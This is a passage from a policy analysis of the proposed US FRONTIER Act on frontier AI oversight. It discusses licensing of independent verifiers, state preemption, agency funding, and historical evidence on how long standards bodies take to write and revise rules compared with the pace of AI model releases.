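| Minimum requirements for frameworks | 180 days | Large developers must still publish frameworks after a year, but need only cover the topics listed in the bill |
| Criteria for significant changes to a model | 180 days | Developers must rely on the bill's general definition |
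| Channel for reporting incidents | 180 days | Developers have nowhere to send the reports they owe within 72 hours |
| Rules for licensing IVOs | 180 days | Nobody can get a licence, so the duty to hire an IVO doesn't begin |
| First IVO licence | None | The duty to hire an IVO doesn't begin |

The last two delays would do the most harm. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first IVO got its licence six months later, very large developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first assessments might not arrive until mid-2029. Each month's delay in licensing would postpone the assessments by a month, with no final date, so an administration that opposed the system could stop it by licensing nobody.

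EU lawmakers faced the same choice over the AI Act's high-risk duties and preferred fixed dates to tying the duties to the completion of standards. With a fixed date for the IVO duty, however, companies might have to hire verifiers before enough of them existed. Congress could give companies a fallback, such as an assessment by a government laboratory, if no licensed IVO could take them on.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this provision is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The provision has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, whether or not the federal rules were ready.

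Large developers would then have a year before they had to publish a federal framework. If courts read the ban as covering existing state laws, as the sponsors intend, California's requirement could lapse a year before its replacement began. Developers would probably keep their published frameworks, but no law would require them to follow those frameworks during the gap. The federal duty to publish a report with each new model would start at once, which would help a little. Congress could avoid the gap by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

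*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, makes a related objection, that displacing named state laws is "a bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review. Supporters can reply that a developer serving the whole country shouldn't need a different safety report for each state. The June draft would have gone further in one respect by displacing any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call (2026) reported that this included a California law requiring summaries of training data. But the draft's ban on state laws would have expired after three years, while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date.

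### Money for the rule-writers

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft describes a much better-funded system than the FRONTIER Act's. The government's AI centre would have licensed the IVOs, with $100 million a year authorised for 2027 to 2029, additional fees, and power to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The FRONTIER Act authorises no money for the Under Secretary's office and allows fees only to cover the cost of registering large developers.

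*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the office in only one line of its definitions. Someone would have to choose and vet the Under Secretary, who would then have to hire staff and write three sets of rules in 180 days. The law requires public comment on such rules, and if that took 60 days, only 120 would remain for everything else.

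H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for NIST's centre from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte called insufficient. Roll Call reports that Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, also wants a larger figure but didn't want the argument over money to delay the bill. The $20 million is twice the centre's 2026 ceiling of $10 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law.

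This is the strongest argument against leaving the standards to government officials. Advocates of government rules can answer that Congress could still amend the bill to restore the money and hiring powers from the June draft. More money might not be enough, though. According to the LessWrong post, NIST's centre will probably struggle in the near future, especially after the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, but a new office would probably not be an improvement.

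### The case for private verifiers

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government. In this view, the Commerce Department should set licensing criteria and intervene only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The paper also suggests that competition might produce better tests. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete.

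In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and narrower limits on state law. OpenAI also supports mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It could support even strict audits, because it can afford them more easily than a smaller competitor and may prefer one federal system to several state ones.

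Developers would choose their own verifiers, so an IVO that wanted to keep a valuable client would have a reason to be lenient. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over disasters caused by models they assessed. Without this protection, few organisations would enter a business in which one mistake could cost them billions. The bill does include some safeguards against leniency. The government would see each report at the same time as the developer and could order another assessment to check the findings. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous.

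Those safeguards depend on someone in government who can recognise a bad assessment, so private verifiers would reduce the need for public expertise but not remove it. The Under Secretary would approve or reject other people's plans, a role similar to FERC's over the power grid, and would need enough engineers to do it well.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. An auditor who arrives six months after a decision may find only the developer's later explanation of it. The bill makes developers and IVOs keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it doesn't explicitly require developers to record each safety decision as they make it. The Under Secretary could add that requirement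 to the minimum rules for frameworks.

The FRONTIER Act also dropped the June draft's protections for employees who report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an employee could still report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but would have no new protection against being fired for it. Employees often know about a problem before an auditor does, so restoring the protections would be an easy way to improve the audits.

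### Developers' own frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The law does not require state approval or an outside audit of the framework, though developers must describe how they use outside assessors. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

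New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model after Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed a frontier AI bill shortly before the Great American AI Act draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

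A late standard can't delay these laws because the developers' duties don't depend on one. SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Developers can also revise a framework in days when a new model behaves unexpectedly, which no standards body could do.

The weakness of SB 53 is that a developer can set itself an easy test. For example, a company could promise to withhold any model that gives "substantial" help to someone building a weapon, then decide for itself what counts as substantial. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier sponsored a stricter bill that required outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

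Defenders of these laws can reply that a published promise is much more useful than a private one. Competitors, journalists and researchers can compare the frameworks, and a state can punish a company for breaking its own. California also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for companies to break their promises or quietly weaken them. It does less about promises that were too weak to begin with, which is the problem the federal bill's IVOs are meant to solve.

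California also uses the 10^26 threshold. Starting in January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, but only the legislature can change them. This process is slower than letting an official decide, but it allows the threshold to go down as well as up.

### Which edition of NIST's framework counts

Other states let companies use compliance with NIST's work as a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the generative AI companion to NIST's framework, or with another recognised framework.

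The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document, so a new edition would count as soon as NIST published it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as originally passed, similarly gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while complying with the latest version of NIST's AI framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Colorado postponed that law in 2025 before it took effect, so its wording is mainly useful as an example of drafting.

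Citing the latest edition avoids the problem that left defence contractors following an old cybersecurity guideline, but it gives NIST some power over state law. If NIST removed a section on discrimination from its framework, for example, a Texas company could qualify for the legal defence without doing what that section had recommended, even though the Texas legislature had not voted on the change. For this reason, courts in some states have objected to laws that automatically adopt future federal rules.

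Companies that had followed the old edition might also lose their defence on the day a new one appeared. The word "substantially" gives them some room, and a grace period of six months or a year would give them more. Referring to the latest edition keeps a law up to date only if NIST revises its work, and the generative AI companion dates from July 2024.

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, without naming a particular standard. This keeps the law from going out of date, but two companies can choose different standards and both comply.

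### Tests that lapse if the tester is late

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the government to test a model before release. A law that did would have to specify what happens if the tester doesn't finish in time. It could let the developer release the model after a fixed period unless the tester has objected. This would protect developers from queues like the one for encryption certificates.

American drug law also once used automatic approval. Under a 1938 Act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped it. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors in other countries then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application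 in March 1962. Congress ended automatic approval later that year.

The main danger of a lapsing test, as this case shows, is that an overworked reviewer can approve a dangerous product by doing nothing. Kelsey prevented this only because she could restart the clock. An AI law could likewise pause the deadline while a developer owed the tester information, so that the developer would not benefit from stalling. Some tests, such as a large uplift trial, would still take longer than any short deadline allows.

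Supporters of a deadline can argue that indefinitely delaying a safe and useful model also does harm. That argument is stronger when the company runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model if a later test finds a problem. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and the release is permanent. A sensible law could therefore let the testing requirement lapse at the deadline for models that stay on the company's servers, but require approval before a company publishes weights.

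The FRONTIER Act sets time limits on emergency orders, which let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the suspension ends, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order without materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new written findings each time.

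## How the cases compare on speed, capacity, capture and revision

The FRONTIER Act would give a new federal office 180 days to write its minimum requirements. None of the mandates in the table below produced an approved standard in less than eight months. For the three encryption standards, the mandate date is when NIST first asked the public for help. The power-grid dates are when FERC approved the standards, and the AI Act date is when the Commission cited the first standard.

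| Case | Mandate | First standard | First conforming product | Common use | First substantive revision | Binding on | Who held the pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | May 1973 | January 1977 | Unknown | 1980s, in banking | 1999 | Federal agencies | IBM, with the NSA |
| Encryption product testing (FIPS 140) | None | January 1994 | Unknown | Unknown | May 2001 | Federal agencies | NIST |
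| AES | January 1997 | November 2001 | Unknown | Unknown | None | Federal agencies | Outside cryptographers, chosen by NIST |
| Voting machines | October 2002 | December 2005 | Early 2009 | Unknown | March 2015 | Nobody, except through state law | Committee chaired by NIST's director |
| Federal security controls (SP 800-53) | December 2002 | February 2005 | No product test | Unknown | December 2006 | Federal agencies | NIST |
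| Grid cybersecurity | August 2005 | January 2008 | By 2010 | 2010, by law | November 2013 | Power companies | Industry team at NERC |
| Smart grid | December 2007 | January 2010 | Already on sale | Unknown | February 2012 | Nobody | NIST, listing private standards |
| Cybersecurity Framework | February 2013 | February 2014 | No product test | Unknown | April 2018 | Nobody | NIST |
| Grid physical security | March 2014 | November 2014 | October 2015 | Unknown | September 2026 | Power companies | Industry team at NERC |
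| Post-quantum encryption | December 2016 | August 2024 | Unknown | October 2025, for web key exchange | None yet | Federal agencies | Outside cryptographers, chosen by NIST |
| NIST's AI framework | January 2021 | January 2023 | No product test | Unknown | None yet | Nobody | NIST |
| AI Act standards | May 2023 | October 2026, for one subject | None yet | None yet | None yet | Nobody, but they support legal duties | European committee |
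| Tests for dangerous AI models | October 2023 | Unfinished | None yet | None yet | None yet | Nobody | NIST |
| AI code of practice | August 2024 | July 2025 | No product test | Over two dozen signatories by August 2025 | None yet | Nobody | Experts chosen by the Commission |

A few entries involve judgement. The Cybersecurity Framework's 2018 changes were small. Counting only the larger 2024 edition would raise its revision time from about four years to ten. For grid cybersecurity, the table counts version 5, which changed how companies decide which systems the rules cover.

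| Interval | Number of cases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to first standard | 13, one unfinished | 2 years 5 months | 8 months to 7 years 8 months |
| Standard to first certified product or compulsory compliance | 7 editions | Just under 3 years | 11 months to 4 years 5 months |
| First standard to first substantive revision | 13, five unrevised | 7 years 4 months | 1 year 10 months to over 22 years |

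The unfinished tests for dangerous AI models have already taken longer than the median, so the median won't change however long they take. The middle row covers two editions of the voting guidelines and five grid rules. Companies don't have to meet two of the grid rules until 2028. There is no median for common use because too few cases have a date for it.

Eight of the thirteen standards have been revised, after a median of 6 years 7 months. That figure makes revision look faster than it is because it leaves out the five that have not yet been revised. The table therefore uses survival analysis, which includes all thirteen and gives a median of 7 years 4 months.

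A long wait for revision isn't always a failure. AES has gone 25 years without a substantive change because it hasn't needed one, whereas DES went 22 years without one because there was no replacement.

### Testing the explanations

The grid's physical-security rule is the best evidence that deadlines work, because NERC wrote it in 11 weeks under a 90-day deadline but took almost four years to revise it later without one. The AI Act standards fit this pattern least well, because the first arrived 18 months after the original deadline.

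Under the AI Act, a small group of experts wrote the code of practice in 11 months, while a committee took 41 months to get one standard cited. But the code applies to fewer companies and has less legal effect, so the choice of who wrote each text explains only part of the gap. The physical-security rule fits this pattern worst, because a team of industry volunteers wrote its text and put it to a ballot, yet it was the fastest in the table.

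Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* gives a theoretical reason to expect committees to be slow. It models consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until another gives up. The benefit of waiting is that it favors better proposals, whose sponsors tend to hold out longer. In the model, letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks can produce better results than waiting or choosing at random, even if the outsider doesn't know which proposal is best. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had a similar power to end arguments.

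Binding standards took longer to draft than voluntary ones, but most of the difference comes from encryption standards. The six binding standards with a mandate took a median of about 37 months, compared with 25 for the seven voluntary ones. Three of the six were for encryption, which needed years of mathematical testing, and without them the median for binding standards is 26 months. The Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary and was finished in a year, best fits the idea that binding force slows drafting. The voting guidelines fit it worst, because they are also voluntary under federal law but took more than three years to write and another nine to revise.

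A testing stage can only explain delays after publication. The clearest example is version 2.0 of the voting guidelines, which no machine passed for 53 months. The grid's network-monitoring rule is the main counterexample, because companies got more than three years to comply even though the rule has no laboratory stage.

Unsteady funding explains the backlog in NIST's database of software flaws better than it explains any other case, though it was not the only cause. It explains the queue for certifying encryption products least well, because that queue grew even though fee income rose with the workload, and the queue shrank after NIST had lost staff.

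Agreement on what to measure best explains why some AI Act standards were finished before others. The same committee, working under the same law and deadline, finished the standard on company procedures while still working on bias and accuracy, which are harder to measure. The Cybersecurity Framework fits this explanation worst, because NIST finished it in a year with no agreed way to measure security.

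These explanations overlap, and 13 mandates are too few to separate them. NIST also took part in most of the cases. The pattern with the fewest exceptions is that standards bodies write quickly when they leave the hardest decisions to others. The four fastest texts in the table all fit this pattern. Power companies design their own plans for protecting substations, AI developers who sign the code justify the level of risk they accept, and organisations using either of NIST's frameworks choose their own targets.

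### Studies of many standards

The best study of delay covers the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open organisation that writes many of the internet's technical standards. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) followed 2,601 drafts from 249 of its working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003. Over that period the internet became a commercial network, and companies' share of the participants rose from about half to more than 80%.

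Companies might join the groups with the hardest problems, so comparing groups with many and few company members would not be enough. The study therefore also uses the working groups' informational and experimental texts, which go through the same review but don't become standards. A difficult technology or a slow chair should delay both kinds of document, but companies have little reason to fight over a text that nobody has to follow.

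Standards took 774 days on average and the other documents 595. Simcoe found that each extra percentage point of companies on a group's mailing list widened this gap by 7.8 days. Going from 60% companies to 90% would add 234 days, or nearly eight months. The effect was largest for applications, where the technology was changing fastest. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors had less to trade in a compromise.

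The estimated effect falls to 5.4 days per percentage point when documents are compared within the same working group, and rises to 12.3 after a correction for the possibility that authors turned contested standards into informational texts. Simcoe doesn't claim that the delays were bad for users, since a longer argument can produce a better standard. The study covers compatibility standards, which benefit everyone once they exist. A company facing a costly safety standard may prefer to have none, so delays could be worse for safety standards.

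Internet standard-setting did not get faster afterwards. Huitema's *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* found an average of 3 years and 4 months from first draft to publication. Drafts spent 2 years and 10 months of that in working groups, so faster editing or final approval would save little time.

Europe's delays are spread more evenly across the process. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) attributes only three of the six years that a harmonised standard takes to drafting and reaching consensus. CEN and CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) puts drafting at 3.1 years for standards that begin in Europe and 4.4 for those based on international work. This suggests that the AI committee may have lost less time than it seemed to by writing two key standards on its own.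 In a follow-up, CEN and CENELEC report that offering and citing a finished standard took another 1.2 years. Their figures and the Commission's largely agree, even though each side has a reason to blame the other for the total time.

Standards also tend to stay in force for a long time. In *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, Baron, Blind and Pohlmann studied 3,551 international computing and telecommunications standards issued between 1988 and 2008. By 2010, standards bodies had withdrawn 367 of them without a direct successor, or about 1% a year. They were less likely to abandon standards that relied on companies' patents, and updated them more often. Baron and colleagues think companies improve such standards partly to protect their investment, and found some evidence that vested interests delay replacement. Withdrawal is only a rough sign of replacement, because a body may take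 years to withdraw an obsolete standard.

Reviews of regulatory precedents for AI contain less evidence on speed. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on five workshop sessions on banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. Speakers on workplace safety said that the US regulator can take 10 to 12 years to make a rule. Every finished standard in the table, including the post-quantum ones, took less time. This comparison is some of the best evidence for delegation, although 10 to 12 years is how long a rule can take rather than the average, and workplace rules bind private employers directly. The workshop used hand-picked cases and had no common measure for comparing them. Its advice to update cybersecurity standards in small steps fits the experience with the voting guidelines.

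*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic search for precedents. It scored US federal agencies on how restrictive their rules are, how many of their staff have doctorates, how heavily they fine large companies, and how often their rules mention risk assessment and uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, scoring almost twice as high as the Federal Reserve, which came second.

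These rankings are meant only for choosing cases to study, and they are useful for that. Three of the five measures count words in regulations, which can mislead. For example, the Food and Drug Administration scores zero for assessing uncertainty, though much of its work is judging uncertain evidence about drugs. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also dropped a measure of attention to rare disasters because the results weren't valid, and they did not measure how quickly agencies write or revise rules. NIST, which writes standards but doesn't regulate, is not among their top agencies.

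### Capture by companies and by agencies

Companies often influence standards, and much of that influence is visible. The strongest evidence comes from the power grid, where public records show which exceptions NERC put in its drafts and FERC then restricted. The similarity between NIST's guidance on secure software and Microsoft's in-house method is weaker evidence. For the AI Act standards, critics have shown only that companies had the opportunity to influence the text.

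Research on product standards suggests that companies gain influence mainly by getting involved early. For *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) surveyed standards experts at companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002. The companies made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. About 32% replied, giving 1,385 responses. Early involvement was the most highly rated reason for success, and 73% of American companies and 79% of European ones called it important.

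The procedures of the main international bodies help explain this. A committee settles a standard's scope first and its details later, and it doesn't normally reopen earlier decisions. The public enquiry is the last chance to change the text. By then, 83% of the European companies typically knew about a new standard that affected them, compared with less than 70% of the American ones. Büthe and Mattli attribute the difference to how standards bodies are organised nationally. Most European countries have a single body that passes on information, while hundreds of American bodies compete and often share what they know only with members.

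*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), a summary of a book based on surveys of more than 2,000 companies, reports that European interests tend to win in product standards and American ones in financial rules. So the side with more economic power doesn't always win. In the surveys, a company's size also had no effect on how often it took part, after controlling for other factors. But one of those factors was having had staff on a standards committee before, which a large company can more easily afford.

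The survey measured what companies believed about their own success and left out consumer groups and trade unions. The European Commission found that small firms and civil society groups take part more than they used to but often have little effect, partly because they lack money and skills. Both findings are about influence, which becomes capture only if the standard serves one party at others' expense.

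Evidence of capture by government agencies is stronger in individual cases, but nearly all of it concerns the NSA. The agency's own history confirms that it sought a shorter DES key. The case against it over Dual EC is circumstantial but strong, while the suspicion about the elliptic curves now looks mostly wrong. The White House's pressure on the EAC was political control exercised in public, which is easier to see and challenge than a hidden weakness.

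Büthe and Mattli found little sign of governments shaping standards, but their survey could easily have missed an agency like the NSA. They asked companies how often they sought a government's help, and only 0.2% of the American companies said they often asked the Commerce Department. An intelligence agency acting secretly on its own behalf would not appear in those answers.

Capture by companies has therefore been more common in these cases, but capture by an agency has been more dangerous because it was harder to detect. A regulator can find an overly generous exception by reading the draft, as FERC did, but nobody could have found the secret number behind Dual EC that way.

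### Standards and AI releases

AI changes much faster than most of the technologies in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the best systems as improving significantly from month to month. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, argues that a standard's requirements must either keep up with this pace or stay abstract, and that abstract requirements give companies and auditors little guidance.

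Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 4 in May, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These five major releases spanned 346 days and came about 2.8 months apart on average. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks models could complete with a success rate of about 50% had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

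The median time to a first standard in the table is 29 months. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every seven months, as METR estimates, it will double just over four times in that period, so models could handle tasks about 18 times as long by the end. This calculation assumes that the growth rate stays constant and that future standards take as long as the median. The doubling time may be shorter than seven months, because METR also saw signs of faster growth in 2024.

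| Interval | Median | Major releases by one developer | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to first standard | 29 months | 10 | 18 times |
| Standard to first certified product or compulsory compliance | About 34 months | 12 | 29 times |
| First standard to first substantive revision | 88 months | 31 | About 6,100 times |

The last figure extends the trend too far to be a forecast. It would mean that models could do one-hour tasks when a standard was published and tasks requiring three years of full-time work by its first revision. Some requirements would age much more slowly, such as a rule that a company must name the person responsible for safety, but a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network could be out of date after a few releases.

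A standards body would have to revise its text every 14 months to keep task length from growing more than fourfold between editions. NIST has revised that quickly at least twice. It issued new editions of its federal security controls in December 2006 and December 2007, and it replaced its catalogue of attacks on AI systems in March 2025, 14 months after the first edition.
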